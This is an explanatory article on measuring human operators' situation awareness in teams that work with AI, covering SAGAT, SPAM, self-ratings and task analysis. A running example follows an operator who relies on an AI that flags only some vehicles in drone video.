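# Measuring situation awareness in human-machine teams that include AI

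## Situation awareness, perceived and actual

Situation awareness (SA), also written "situational awareness", is what a person working in a changing situation knows about what is there, what it means and what will happen next. A pilot needs it to keep clear of other aircraft, and an anaesthetist needs it to notice that a patient is getting worse. The concept came out of aviation research some forty years ago and has since spread to other fields. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, counted 2,860 empirical studies in eleven fields. Driving (600 studies) and health care (572) now each account for more of them than aviation (428).

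Military buyers often require a new system to maintain or improve its users' SA, and testers must then determine whether it does. They do this in operational tests, in which representative users take the system through realistic missions, usually before it enters service. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) find that testers measure SA inconsistently, rarely do so objectively and rely heavily on surveys. AI makes the problem more pressing. When software finds, sorts or acts on information for an operator, she may end up knowing either more or less about the situation, and she cannot always tell which.

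The commonly used definition of situation awareness (SA) comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future. A gap at any level can lead to a poor decision. Green and colleagues give the example of an air traffic controller, who perceives which aircraft are in the airspace and where they are (level 1), understands where each one is going and how the weather affects it (level 2), and projects whether two courses will cross (level 3). When an aircraft turns on her instruction, she has to perceive its position again.

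Which information is relevant depends on the operator's goals. The controller needs to know only the facts about the airspace that affect her decisions. A novice searches for each item and pieces the picture together, while an expert picks out a few items and infers the rest. This is quicker but can go wrong when the facts break the usual pattern, as when an aircraft's type does not match the one on the controller's flight strip. An expert who relies too much on expectation can lose SA without noticing.

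### The operator and the flagged vehicles

Suppose an operator reviews vehicles that an AI flags in drone video. The AI correctly flags twelve of the thirty vehicles in the area. The operator checks all twelve and learns the type, position and heading of each. She does not know about the other eighteen, or that the AI ever misses vehicles.

At level 1, she is aware of only twelve of the thirty vehicles, which also makes her awareness at the higher levels worse. She takes the twelve trucks on the northern road for a supply run (level 2) and expects them to reach the bridge within the hour and unload (level 3). If she could also see the eighteen vehicles on the southern road, she would recognise a much larger force moving on two routes and expect something quite different.

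Perceived SA is how aware operators say or believe they are. Actual SA is how well their knowledge matches the ground truth, an independent record of the true state of the situation, and of the AI, at the moment of the test. Testers measure actual SA with queries, which are factual questions with right or wrong answers. For example, an operator who checks vehicles flagged by an AI may honestly say after a mission that she understood the situation very well, because every flag she checked was right, the work was manageable and nothing surprised her. Yet her answers to queries may be wrong. She may say that there are twelve vehicles in the area when there are thirty, that the southern road is clear when it is not, and that the AI is finding nearly all of the vehicles when it is finding 40 percent.

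The queries have to cover more than the AI's output. If the tester had asked only about flagged vehicles, the participant would have answered every question correctly, and the test would have overstated her situation awareness as the survey did, though its numbers would have looked more convincing.

A second operator sees the same twelve flags but knows that the AI is missing vehicles on the southern road, though not how many. In the survey he rates himself as mediocre because he is worried about what he cannot see. He knows more than the first operator but rates himself lower, so a tester who relied on the survey would rank the two in the wrong order.

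Green and colleagues reasonably hold that neither subjective nor objective measures are inherently better, because they capture different information. Perceived SA is worth measuring because people act on what they believe, so an operator who thinks her picture is complete will not send a second drone. But perceived SA cannot replace a measure of actual SA, and Green and colleagues caution testers against relying on surveys where SA is a critical part of the system under test. Good task performance does not prove good SA either. Better SA makes good decisions more likely but does not guarantee them, and decisions can turn out well even when SA is poor. The first operator, for example, performs perfectly if the task is to confirm or reject flags.

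### Neighbouring concepts

Workload is the mental, physical and time demands of a task relative to what the operator has available. Twelve flags in an hour feel like light work, partly because she does not know about the other eighteen. Trust is her willingness to rely on the AI, which may be high only because she has never noticed a miss. A mental model is her general picture of how the system works, for instance that it compares shapes in the video with vehicles it has learned to recognise. Knowledge of the system's limits is also general; she may have learned in training that the AI is bad at detecting vehicles under trees. SA would be knowing that trees cover the southern road, that vehicles are probably on it, and that the AI is therefore missing them now.

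Situation awareness (SA) differs from a mental model largely in how quickly it changes. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes SA as a model of the situation that needs constant updating, set within more general mental models that change slowly. An operator can pass a written examination on the system and still have poor SA during a mission. *Human-AI Teaming* also counts the AI itself among the things an operator has to be aware of, including its current status, what information it has and how well it is likely to perform next.

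Experiments partly support treating SA, workload and trust as separate. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, measured SA and workload in people who operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. SA fell by about 20 percent as workload rose, so the two are connected, but a low workload score does not prove high SA. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested twenty-four US Army aviators in four sessions of a simulated multitasking test. They varied whether the display showed the automation's state and reasons, and whether pilots chose when to hand over a task or had the handoff forced on them. The more informative display raised workload, which the researchers had not expected. The type of handoff affected trust more than the display did, and both features affected SA. This pattern suggests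 that workload, SA and trust are distinct, because measures of the same thing should have changed together. With only twenty-four pilots, however, the study could have missed real effects, so the display's effect on trust (p = .098) is better treated as unresolved than as absent.

AI safety researchers also use "situational awareness" to mean an AI model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) use the term in this sense, which is a different subject from situation awareness in human-machine teams.

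### Validity, reliability and sensitivity

A measure of SA is valid if it captures SA and not something else, reliable if it gives consistent results, and sensitive if it detects a difference in SA that exists between conditions. A measure can have one of these qualities and lack the others. If the first operator repeats the same kind of mission three times with the same AI, she may rate her understanding six out of seven each time. Her ratings are perfectly consistent, while her actual knowledge of the vehicles stays at 40 percent. With a better AI that finds twenty-eight of the thirty vehicles, her knowledge more than doubles. If she still rates herself at six, the survey is not sensitive to the change that the tester most wants to detect.

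*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one questionnaire on which people rate their own situation awareness reached a Cronbach's alpha of .76 among nursing students. Cronbach's alpha rises towards 1 as the items of a questionnaire agree more closely with one another, and many researchers treat .70 as the threshold for acceptable agreement. The students' answers were therefore reasonably consistent across items, but alpha does not measure whether those answers matched the actual state of the patient.

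Validity is harder to establish, and researchers test it in several ways. They check whether a measure agrees with other measures of SA (convergent validity), whether it is distinct from measures of other concepts such as workload (discriminant validity), whether it predicts performance (predictive validity) and whether it covers everything that SA includes (content validity). Eye tracking, for example, shows where people look, so it covers level 1 well but little of levels 2 and 3. Each check depends on something besides the measure being tested. Agreement with another SA measure is weak evidence if that other measure is poor, and two surveys may agree because both record confidence.

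Reviewers commonly assess a measure's sensitivity by the share of studies in which it detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between novices and experts. This is a stricter test than whether two instruments agree, but it assumes that the theory's prediction is correct.

### Four families of measures

The broadest survey of the evidence is a meta-review (a systematic review of systematic reviews) by Moens and colleagues. They searched five databases up to February 2025, screened 2,254 articles and kept 14 reviews. Those reviews draw on at least 477 separate primary studies, about a tenth of which appear in more than one review, and describe 38 distinct tools.

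Moens and colleagues sorted the tools into four families by combining two distinctions. A tool relies either on direct questions about SA or on indirect evidence, such as where a person looks. Its score rests either on somebody's judgement or on data that require no judgement.

| Family | Where the score comes from | Type | Well-known example | Main findings of Moens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
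| Self-ratings | Operators rate their own SA after the task | Direct, subjective | SART (Situation Awareness Rating Technique) | Cheap and easy to use; mostly weak or no correlation with queries |
| Observer ratings | An expert watches and rates behaviour | Indirect, subjective | SABARS (Situation Awareness Behavioral Rating System) | Mostly developed for health care; reliability varies from tool to tool |
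| Queries | Operators answer factual questions | Direct, objective | SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique) | Strongest evidence of validity; mixed evidence on reliability and disruption |
| Physiological signals | Instruments record eye movements, heart rate or brain activity | Indirect, objective | Eye tracking | Continuous record; signals also respond to workload and stress |

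In the vehicle example, three of these families could easily miss the problem. The operator rates her own awareness highly, and so does an expert who watches her work calmly and methodically. The eye tracker records that she looked at every flagged vehicle. It may also show that she never looked at the southern road, but somebody would have to know that the road mattered to recognize the problem. Queries expose the gap in her awareness if the tester has a record of all thirty vehicles.

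Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT, which puts queries to operators during pauses in a simulation, as current best practice, but they acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence. Only four of the fourteen reviews reported assessing the quality of the studies they covered. The case for SAGAT's validity rests on reviews by Endsley, who devised it, though these cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers. Of the 38 tools, 26 had been used with healthcare professionals, and none of the fourteen reviews focused on human-AI teams. The ranking of the four families is therefore a reasonable starting point for such teams, but it still needs testing on them.

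Researchers also disagree about what SA is. One critic quoted in the meta-review called it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others place awareness in the whole system of people, tools and displays, and regard a test of one person's knowledge as too narrow. Moens and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure SA without assuming something about what it is. SAGAT was built on the three-level model, and researchers often check other tools against SAGAT or that model, which partly explains why SAGAT comes out ahead. The objection has limited force for a tester who wants to know whether an operator has noticed eighteen missing vehicles, since she either knows about them or does not.

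*Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists SAGAT alongside SART among "subjective assessment methods", as other papers do. This label is misleading because the tester scores the operator's answers against the facts, although experts use judgement in choosing the queries. Self-ratings can also be mistaken for measures of actual awareness. In their experiment with thirty participants, Xiao and colleagues compare the eye movements of "higher-SA" and "lower-SA" groups, which they formed from SART scores. The differences they found are therefore between people who rated their awareness higher and people who rated it lower.

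## Establishing what the operator needed to know and what was true

To score an operator's answers, a tester needs a list of what the operator needed to know and a record of what was true when each question was asked. In the vehicle-flagging mission, a tester without the list would probably ask only about the flagged vehicles, because those are what the screen shows. The tester could also ask how many vehicles were in the area, but would need the record to tell that "twelve" was wrong. An error in the list or the record affects the score and looks like the operator's error.

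### Goal-directed task analysis

Testers usually produce the list by goal-directed task analysis, in which an analyst interviews experts and works from the operator's goals and decisions to the information they require. Debra Jones and Mica Endsley describe the procedure in a chapter of Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005). An ordinary task analysis records what people do, such as filling in a report or calling a colleague, but tasks change with the technology, so Jones and Endsley start from goals. A pilot navigates differently in an automated cockpit but still needs to know where the aircraft is and how far it has strayed from its course.

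The list of what an operator needs to know includes the information the operator would ideally have, even if no present system supplies it. In a test of AI, this rule keeps the list from being limited to what the AI shows.

The analyst first reads manuals and job descriptions to learn the experts' language, but tries not to settle on an answer before the interviews. He then interviews the experts one at a time, because the most vocal person in a group can drown out a dissenter. Two hours is about the limit for a session, and a second interviewer helps. He drafts a tree from his notes, with one overall goal at the top, typically three to six main goals beneath it, and subgoals below those. Under each subgoal he lists the decisions the operator has to make, phrased as questions. Under each decision he lists the information needed to answer it, sorted into perception, comprehension and projection.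 A question that asks for a single fact belongs among the information requirements. Jones and Endsley also advise against phrasing decisions as yes-or-no questions, though their own example for an Army intelligence officer includes "Can I safely deploy my assets?"

The analyst next takes the draft back to the experts and revises it after each round. They review one branch at a time because the whole tree tends to overwhelm people. In a reply to Dulude (2024) in the professional forum thread *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, Endsley explained that she usually drafts the tree from the first interview and background knowledge, then uses its gaps to direct the later interviews. The work often takes three to ten sessions. Finally, a larger group of experts checks the tree, and the analyst watches experienced operators at work. If the operators look for something the tree does not contain, the analyst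 finds out why.

### The analysis for the flagged vehicles

Suppose the operator's overall goal is to keep her commander informed about vehicles near the bridge. Her main goals might be to find the vehicles, work out what they are doing, and send drones where the commander needs them. One subgoal is to determine what force is approaching the bridge, which requires her to decide "How large a force is coming, and by which routes?" Another subgoal is to keep that force in view, which requires her to decide "Where should the second drone go, and when?"

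For much of the interviewing, the analyst moves experts between levels. One expert says she needs each vehicle's heading. The analyst asks what she does with it, and she explains that heading and spacing show whether vehicles are travelling together, which is a level 2 requirement. Another says he needs to know how strong the force is. That is already a conclusion, so the analyst asks what goes into it and gets the number and type of vehicles on each road (level 1). When the analyst asks what they would do about a large force, both experts start talking about when it will arrive and where the drone will lose track of it (level 3).

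An expert who is used to the AI may simply say, "I check the flags." Checking flags is a task. The analyst asks what it is for, she answers that she wants to know what is on the roads, and the requirement becomes all vehicles, flagged or not. The finished branch might contain these six requirements:

| Level | What the operator needs to know | A query that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number and type of vehicles on each road, flagged or not | How many vehicles are on the southern road? |
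| 1 | Position and heading of the leading vehicle on each road | Where on this blank map is the leading vehicle on the northern road? |
| 2 | Whether the vehicles on the two roads belong to one force | Are the two groups operating together or separately? |
| 2 | How completely the AI is flagging each road | On which road is the AI missing more vehicles? |
| 3 | When each group will reach the bridge | At its present speed, when will the first vehicle reach the bridge? |
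| 3 | Where the drone will lose sight of either group | Which stretch of road will hide vehicles in the next ten minutes? |

The levels are an aid to thinking, and some items fit two of them. Jones and Endsley give the example of the distance between two aircraft. The current distance belongs to level 2, and the distance further along their paths belongs to level 3.

### Missing requirements and disagreeing experts

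In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) object that fixed questions reflect the researcher's idea of SA and give operators no credit for knowing anything the questions don't cover. A driver who keeps track of the weather throughout a journey, for example, may never be asked about it. Mutzenich and colleagues instead played eight videos of real roads to ten licensed drivers, stopped each one, and asked what was happening and what would happen next. They used the answers to build a taxonomy of what people notice, which they intend to use for writing queries.

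Open descriptions of this kind are a sensible way to find gaps in a list, but they cannot replace it. The first operator would describe twelve trucks on the northern road in detail, and an analyst could not tell from her description that there was anything on the southern road. Open descriptions are also not entirely unprompted. People in a pilot study were unsure what to say, so Mutzenich and colleagues added an example.

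Experts also disagree about what information they need. If one expert never uses a piece of information but others do, Jones and Endsley keep it, because the first may never have been in a situation that required it. That rule is good for designing a display, which should serve everybody, but it works less well for a test, because an operator could lose marks for ignoring something that half the experts ignore too. A tester would do better to keep the full list as a pool and draw scored queries from the items that most experts say would change a decision. This still requires judgement, and Jones and Endsley acknowledge "a fair degree of subjectivity" on the part of both analyst and experts.

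### Needs that change with role and moment

A list of what one operator needs to know may be wrong for a colleague, or for the same operator an hour later. In *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed sixteen people who had repeatedly worked with robots, in ten applications including search and rescue, apple picking and surgical training. All sixteen agreed that the awareness they needed varied during a mission. Fifteen linked this variation to how well the robot could act on its own, fourteen to how critical or difficult the task was, and eight to their own role, which often shifted from controlling the robot to monitoring it.

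Operators usually needed to know less as autonomy increased. But two operators said they needed to know more when a robot could change its own level of autonomy, because they also had to notice each change and judge whether it was appropriate. People who supervised several robots said they needed a broad picture of the mission and could not follow each machine in detail.

All sixteen interviewees agreed that the required level of situation awareness fluctuates, but this agreement deserves some caution. The interviewers explained the three-level model beforehand and asked how the required level fluctuates, which invites agreement, and fourteen of the interviewees worked in robotics research or engineering. The examples are more persuasive than the agreement. An operator who shares aircraft manufacturing work with a robot has little to attend to while the robot waits for input, whereas a drone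 pilot has a lot to attend to when the drone loses track of its position.

Senaratne and colleagues draw the required level of awareness as a band that rises and falls over the mission, and they name the ways an operator can leave it. She may know more than she needs, which can tire her without improving the result, or she may know too little or have something wrong. She may also realise late that the robot needs help, or never realise it. A tester can only distinguish late from never if the record shows when the need arose, so each requirement should include a time as well as a topic. For example, the operator may need only a rough count of the trucks while they are an hour away, but she needs an accurate one once they are close enough for the commander to decide whether to close the bridge.

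Each role needs its own list of information requirements. The National Academies point out that people in large military operations differ greatly in the information they need, and that it does not help a team if one member knows something but the member who needs it does not. Bolstad and Cuevas (2010), in *Integrating Situation Awareness Assessment Into Test and Evaluation*, separate the requirements that several members share from those that belong to one position. The vehicle operator and her commander both need to know the size of the force, but only the operator needs to know where trees will block the camera.

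### Where the truth comes from

The easiest source of ground truth is a simulator, which can log the position and state of every object at every moment. In a field test, satellite-positioning recorders can log only the vehicles' positions, and their clocks need to match the one used to time the queries. A truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres in thirty seconds, so a small timing error can cause a correct answer to be scored as wrong. In both settings, the AI's outputs have to be logged as well.

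Testers who script the events know the correct answers in advance. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared augmented-reality glasses with a phone display. Thirty people worked alongside a robot dog in a cluttered room that stood in for a disaster site. At three fixed points, the researchers froze the task and asked six questions, three about the robot and three about the surroundings. Just before the first freeze, a remote-control car shot out from behind a table. At the second, the participant faced an overhead obstacle while the robot was in the other half of the room, and at the third, a researcher walked in looking at a phone. Another researcher steered the robot manually along a set path and timetable, and the team adjusted the length of the participants' puzzles so that the robot would be in the right place at each freeze. Every participant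 therefore faced nearly the same situation, with the same correct answers. Scripting also makes the test less realistic, because a robot on a timetable never does anything its testers did not expect.

Larger exercises combine a script with the judgement of the people running them. In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2016) studied a two-week US Army command-post exercise in which headquarters staff directed a simulated battle. Twice a day, at set times, the exercise stopped and a questionnaire appeared on the screens of about ninety staff in a division and two brigades, one American and one British. Each questionnaire had eight questions on average, drawn from thirty-three that analysts had developed through goal-directed task analysis.

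The researchers needed to know what was coming, so they consulted the exercise's lead planner, who decided the best times to ask. They chose questions about the important events due before each questionnaire, and experts adapted the questions during the exercise to what was actually happening. The correct answers came from the simulation's record of events and from the experts who controlled the scenario. Everyone received the same questions, but the right answer depended on the unit because the civilian unrest differed between the two brigades' sectors.

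This shows that factual queries can work in an organisation of realistic size, though several design choices limit what can be concluded from the scores. The questions were not specific to roles, so a logistics officer who could not name the last group of detainees may have lost a mark for something she had no reason to know. Buchler and colleagues counted unanswered questions as wrong, so the scores do not distinguish people who ran out of time from people who were mistaken. The questions also came at fixed times, so staff who noticed the pattern could prepare for them.

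In free play, where two forces manoeuvre against each other as they choose, there may be no planner who knows what is due to happen. Units get lost, vehicles break down unseen, and each side has only a partial account of an engagement. Green and colleagues suggest adding an excursion, a more constrained mission lasting less than a day in which some participants pause to answer queries while testers track what is actually happening. The result describes awareness during the excursion, so a tester who applies it to the free-play battle should report that as an assumption.

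Experts can fill the gaps that instruments leave, but they are better at judging what was true than what the operator believed. Bolstad and Cuevas note that an observer often has more information about the true situation than the busy operator does, but can't fully know what she is thinking. An expert can therefore reasonably supply the right answer to "Are these two groups one force?" but has much less basis for guessing what she would have answered.

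### Marking the answers

Level 1 answers are the easiest to mark because the record usually contains them. A log shows thirty vehicles, and "twelve" is wrong.

At level 2 the operator has to say what the events mean, and logs of position and speed don't record that. The twelve northern trucks may look exactly like a supply run without being one. In a scripted test, whoever wrote the scenario knows what the trucks are. Otherwise, several experts should work through the full record separately and agree on an answer before anyone sees the operators' responses. If they cannot agree, the tester should drop the question, since the score would depend on which expert marked it.

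Level 3 is also difficult to score because the correct answer does not exist yet when the operator gives hers. Suppose she soundly predicts that the trucks will reach the bridge at 10:40, and at 10:20 the commander acts on her report and blocks the road. The trucks never arrive, so her answer is scored as wrong because the commander used it. Mutzenich and colleagues see a related problem in driving, where drivers predict from general experience and have no instruments from which to calculate. Several predictions may be reasonable at once, and a good one can turn out wrong because of an unlikely event.

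One remedy is to state the condition in the question. Qu and colleagues asked which object the person walking through the room would encounter first "if the person continues on their path", and whether the robot could collide with a participant who stayed still. The correct answer can then be worked out from the geometry, whatever happens next. They also used coarse categories, such as ahead or behind and increasing or decreasing, and marked every answer right or wrong. This avoids disputes over marking, but someone who guesses will get a two-way question right half the time on average.

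In the main analysis, the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high for projection (level 3) as for perception (level 1). Part of that gap may come from the questions, because those with more possible answers are harder to guess. Testers can therefore compare two systems on the same level 3 questions with some confidence, but comparing level 3 and level 1 scores within one system is less reliable.

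### How close is close enough

Numerical answers need a tolerance, which the tester can base on the goal analysis. An error is acceptable if it would not change the decision that the information supports. Suppose the second drone takes ten minutes to fly to the bridge and the operator launches it fifteen minutes before she expects the trucks. The drone still arrives in time if the trucks come up to five minutes earlier than she expected, so the tester can accept an estimate that is up to five minutes too late, but no more. An estimate that is too early makes the drone wait longer over the bridge, so the tester might allow a wider margin on that side.

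The same reasoning gives a tolerance for position. The trucks cover half a kilometre a minute, so five minutes is 2.5 kilometres along the road. For the count, the tester would ask the commander what size of force would change his response. If he would respond the same way to any force of twenty-five to thirty-five vehicles, "twenty-seven" is right, though "twelve" would be wrong under any sensible rule.

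The tolerance for a correct answer should be no tighter than the accuracy of the record. If the record holds one position per minute, a truck can move 500 metres between entries, and a tolerance of 200 metres would penalise people for errors in the log. If the tolerance is very wide, nearly everyone passes and the test loses its sensitivity. Testers should set the tolerance before the trial so that they can't pick one that gives the result they want. It also helps to mark the answers again with a narrower and a wider tolerance. If one system's advantage disappears, it was probably an effect of the marking. How marked answers become a score depends on the query technique.

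### Scoring reports instead of answers

Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, propose a way to avoid interrupting operators. Military commanders already issue lists of what they most need to know about the enemy and the surroundings, called essential elements of information, and soldiers already report on them. A tester could compare those reports with known targets. If the commanders are not taking part in the test, experts can write the list beforehand.

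The proposal suits tests of sensors especially well, because the testers decide which targets appear and when. It has three example metrics:

- the percentage of known elements that the operator collected, such as the share of fifty known items on which she reported
- the percentage of requested elements that she satisfied correctly
- the mean time to send out a product, for instance from opening an image to placing an icon on a shared map.

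In the vehicle mission, where each vehicle is one element, the operator scores 12 out of 30, or 40 percent, on the first metric. Green and colleagues define the second metric by the elements requested but describe it as the accuracy of those collected, so she scores 40 percent by their definition and 100 percent by their description. Testers therefore have to state in the test plan which one they use. If she sends each report four minutes after opening the image, the third metric is four minutes, and the vehicles she never reported do not affect it.

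The method keeps the mission realistic and, over a long test, can show how reporting changes from day to day. Free-play battles would still need a constrained excursion to establish what was true. A larger problem is that reports may not reflect what the operator is aware of. She may know about a vehicle but be too busy to report it, or forward an AI's flag without understanding it. If the software sends its flags automatically, the team could score well even if she is paying no attention. The metrics also cover level 1 better than the higher levels, unless the commander's list includes interpretations and forecasts.

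Green and colleagues call the method preliminary until someone has tested and validated it. A reasonable first trial would query the same operators during an excursion and check whether those who report more also know more.

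## Testing operators with questions during the task

Testers can question the operator during the mission. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation and hide the displays before asking questions, so the operator may forget something she knew. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), they leave the task running and time her answers. The displays stay visible, so she can look up something she did not know.

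### A SAGAT session

Endsley set out the procedure in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, conference proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley (1995). Many of her rules are meant to stop people from preparing for the questions.

At the start of a session, the tester explains how to answer each query, then interrupts practice runs until the operator is comfortable with the stops, which usually takes three to five of them. Without this practice, some of her early mistakes would come from misreading the questions. The tester also asks her to carry out the mission as she normally would and to treat the queries as secondary.

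The scored mission runs for at least three to five minutes before the first freeze, so that the operator has time to build a picture of the situation. Later freezes come at random times, at least a minute apart. If freezes came at set times or with particular events, operators would work out the pattern, as they did in earlier studies. They could then prepare for a freeze, or take it as a hint that something important was happening.

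Random timing also means that many freezes fall in quiet moments and may miss a rare event entirely. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used preset stops instead. Six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a mixed-reality headset. Each mission stopped at three points: during normal flight, when a drone lost its satellite positioning, and when that happened while other drones were returning to land. This guaranteed answers about the emergencies, but every pilot flew three missions with the same kinds of stop and could have learned to predict them. A tester who needs both unpredictable timing and coverage of rare events can add a few freezes at scripted events to a larger number of random ones and analyse the two sets separately.

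During a freeze, the simulation stops and every display goes blank. If several people share the simulation, the tester stops them all at the same time and does not let them talk. Outside a simulator, testers have to improvise. In their study with the robot dog, Qu and colleagues turned the display in the participants' glasses white, told participants to stop moving and paused the robot.

A computer draws queries at random from the full pool, covering all three levels of situation awareness, because there is rarely time to ask them all. The tester may include some queries at every freeze, but only alongside a random selection, because people shift their attention towards whatever they know the test will cover. An apparent gain in one area may therefore come with a loss in another.

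The operator should answer every query, even one that seems unimportant, because she may not know the fact that makes it important. The tester should also ask about things that matter less, because asking only about what matters most would show the operator where to look when the mission resumes. Both reasons apply to questions about the southern road for the operator who checks flagged vehicles.

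The number of queries depends on how long each one takes. If each takes eight to twelve seconds, ten to fifteen fit in two minutes. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants answered eighteen yes-or-no questions after each trial, six for each of the three levels of situation awareness, drawn from a bank of 91.

Two minutes is a sensible limit for a stop. Endsley found that people resumed without difficulty after stops of that length, and that they could still recall the situation five or six minutes into a freeze. In one of her experiments, up to three stops in a fifteen-minute trial did no harm. The stop ends when its time is up, however many queries the operator has answered, and the mission resumes from where it froze. Queries the operator saw but left blank count as wrong, and queries the computer did not draw are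 not scored.

One freeze yields very little data, so testers need many. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers per query for each design were enough when the same people tried every design. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), which gave people in automated cars touch-based cues about road conditions, used a minimum of 30 presentations per query over the whole experiment, which left some conditions with fewer than ten answers. The cues showed less of an advantage on individual SAGAT queries than on questions about which scenario the driver was in, and the researchers suspect that reduced statistical power was the reason. Their explanation is plausible. If 70 percent of answers are right with one display and 40 percent with another, the difference is 1.4 standard errors with ten independent answers per display, which could easily be chance, and 2.4 with thirty.

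### Marking single answers and sets

The tester marks an answer right if it falls within a set tolerance, and wrong otherwise. Endsley gives the example of accepting an aircraft's speed to within ten miles an hour, and prefers this method to measuring the size of each error, which is harder to analyse.

Some queries have several correct answers at once. Suppose the map divides each of the two roads into five sections, and the tester asks which of the ten sections now hold vehicles. Xu and colleagues mark such answers by their overlap with the truth:

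Score = |G ∩ R| / |G ∪ R|

G is the true set and R is the operator's answer. The numerator is the number of items in both sets, and the denominator is the number in either. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the operator omits a correct item or includes a wrong one.

If two northern and three southern sections hold vehicles, and the operator names only the two northern ones, she scores 2/5, or 0.40. Her colleague suspects that the AI is missing vehicles on the southern road but does not know where, so he names the same two northern sections and all five southern ones. He scores 5/7, or 0.71, because he has five correct sections out of the seven that were named or held vehicles. But someone who knew nothing and ticked all ten boxes would score 5/10, or 0.50, which is higher than the operator's score. Testers should therefore calculate what indiscriminate answers would score and report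 it beside the result.

The same problem may affect one of Xu and colleagues' own findings. Pilots had to name the buildings where drones were working, and their average score rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with fifteen. There were only five buildings, and with fifteen drones, most of them probably had at least one drone working there. A pilot who named all five would then have scored well without looking.

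That experiment also illustrates why Endsley's protocol calls for scoring the levels separately. On questions about the progress of the mission, perception (level 1) scores rose as the fleet grew, while comprehension (level 2) scores fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The average over all three levels hid most of this change, falling only from 0.76 to 0.70. These figures are rough because the experiment had only six pilots.

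For projection (level 3), Xu and colleagues marked an answer right or wrong by whether it fitted the reason the pilot gave. An answer can then be scored even if the predicted event never happens, but it can also be marked right when the operator reasons well from a false picture of the situation. For example, an operator who knows of only twelve trucks when there are more can give a good reason for expecting twelve at the bridge.

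### One freeze in the vehicle mission

At 10:10 the screens go blank. The leading truck on the northern road is 15 kilometres from the bridge, and the leading vehicle on the southern road is 10 kilometres from it. Both are travelling at 30 kilometres an hour. The operator answers the map query, scoring 0.40, and then answers twelve queries with four choices each.

| Level | Query | Truth | Her answer | Mark |
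|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicles on the northern road | 12 | 12 | Right |
| 1 | Vehicles on the southern road | 18 | None | Wrong |
| 1 | Main type of vehicle on the northern road | Trucks | Trucks | Right |
| 1 | Heading of the leading northern vehicle | East | East | Right |
| 2 | Purpose of the movement | Advance on two routes | Supply run | Wrong |
| 2 | Share of vehicles the AI is flagging | 40 percent | Over 75 percent | Wrong |
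| 2 | Road that poses the greater threat to the bridge | Southern | Northern | Wrong |
| 2 | Spacing of the northern trucks | Closing up | Closing up | Right |
| 3 | Arrival of the first vehicle at present speed | 10:30 | 10:40 | Wrong |
| 3 | Vehicles that will have reached the bridge by 11:00 | 30 | 12 | Wrong |
| 3 | Road the first vehicle will arrive from | Southern | Northern | Wrong |
| 3 | Next section where trees will hide the northern trucks | Section 2 | Section 2 | Right |

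She answered three of the four level 1 questions correctly, and one of four at each of the other levels. All five correct answers concern the northern road.

With four choices, somebody who guessed every time would get a quarter of the answers right on average. The usual correction is

Corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g)

where p is the proportion she got right and g is the proportion expected from guessing. At level 1 this gives (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 67 percent. At levels 2 and 3 it gives zero. Her overall score drops from 42 percent to 22 percent. The correction is larger for yes-or-no questions: twelve right out of eighteen looks like 67 percent, but guessing alone yields nine, and the corrected score is 33 percent.

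Endsley tells testers to encourage guessing and not to penalise it, because a guess often draws on experience that the operator would also use in a real decision. Correcting the total score for guessing fits that advice, since a blind guess does not raise or lower the corrected score on average. If every query has four choices and everybody answers all of them, the correction does not change the operators' ranking. It matters most when a tester compares levels of situation awareness whose queries have different numbers of choices.

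The formula assumes that people who do not know an answer pick one at random, but this operator answered based on her belief that the southern road was empty. Her zero at level 2 therefore does not mean that she was unsure. Testers can learn more by looking at which wrong answers people chose. In variants such as QUASA (Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness), testers also ask people how confident they are in their answers.

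All seven of her mistakes trace back to the vehicles she did not know about, so her twelve answers are not independent pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent would overstate the certainty of the results. The analysis should account for the fact that answers from the same person and the same freeze tend to be correlated.

### SPAM at the same moment

Francis Durso and colleagues introduced SPAM in 1995, in a pilot study of chess players. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when she has time, and answers with her displays in view. Green and colleagues describe the score as the time people take to give correct answers. The wait before she accepts is measured separately and is a better indicator of how busy she is.

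Suppose that at 10:10 the signal appears instead of the freeze. The operator accepts after three seconds and is asked where the leading truck on the northern road is. She has been following it and answers correctly in two seconds. Her sceptical colleague has been searching the southern video, so he has to find the truck on the map, which takes him seven seconds. He might have got it wrong if the screens had been blank. He gets credit under SPAM for knowing where to look, but the extra five seconds show that he did not have the answer in his head. Response time can distinguish between two people who both answer correctly, which is useful when most queries are easy.

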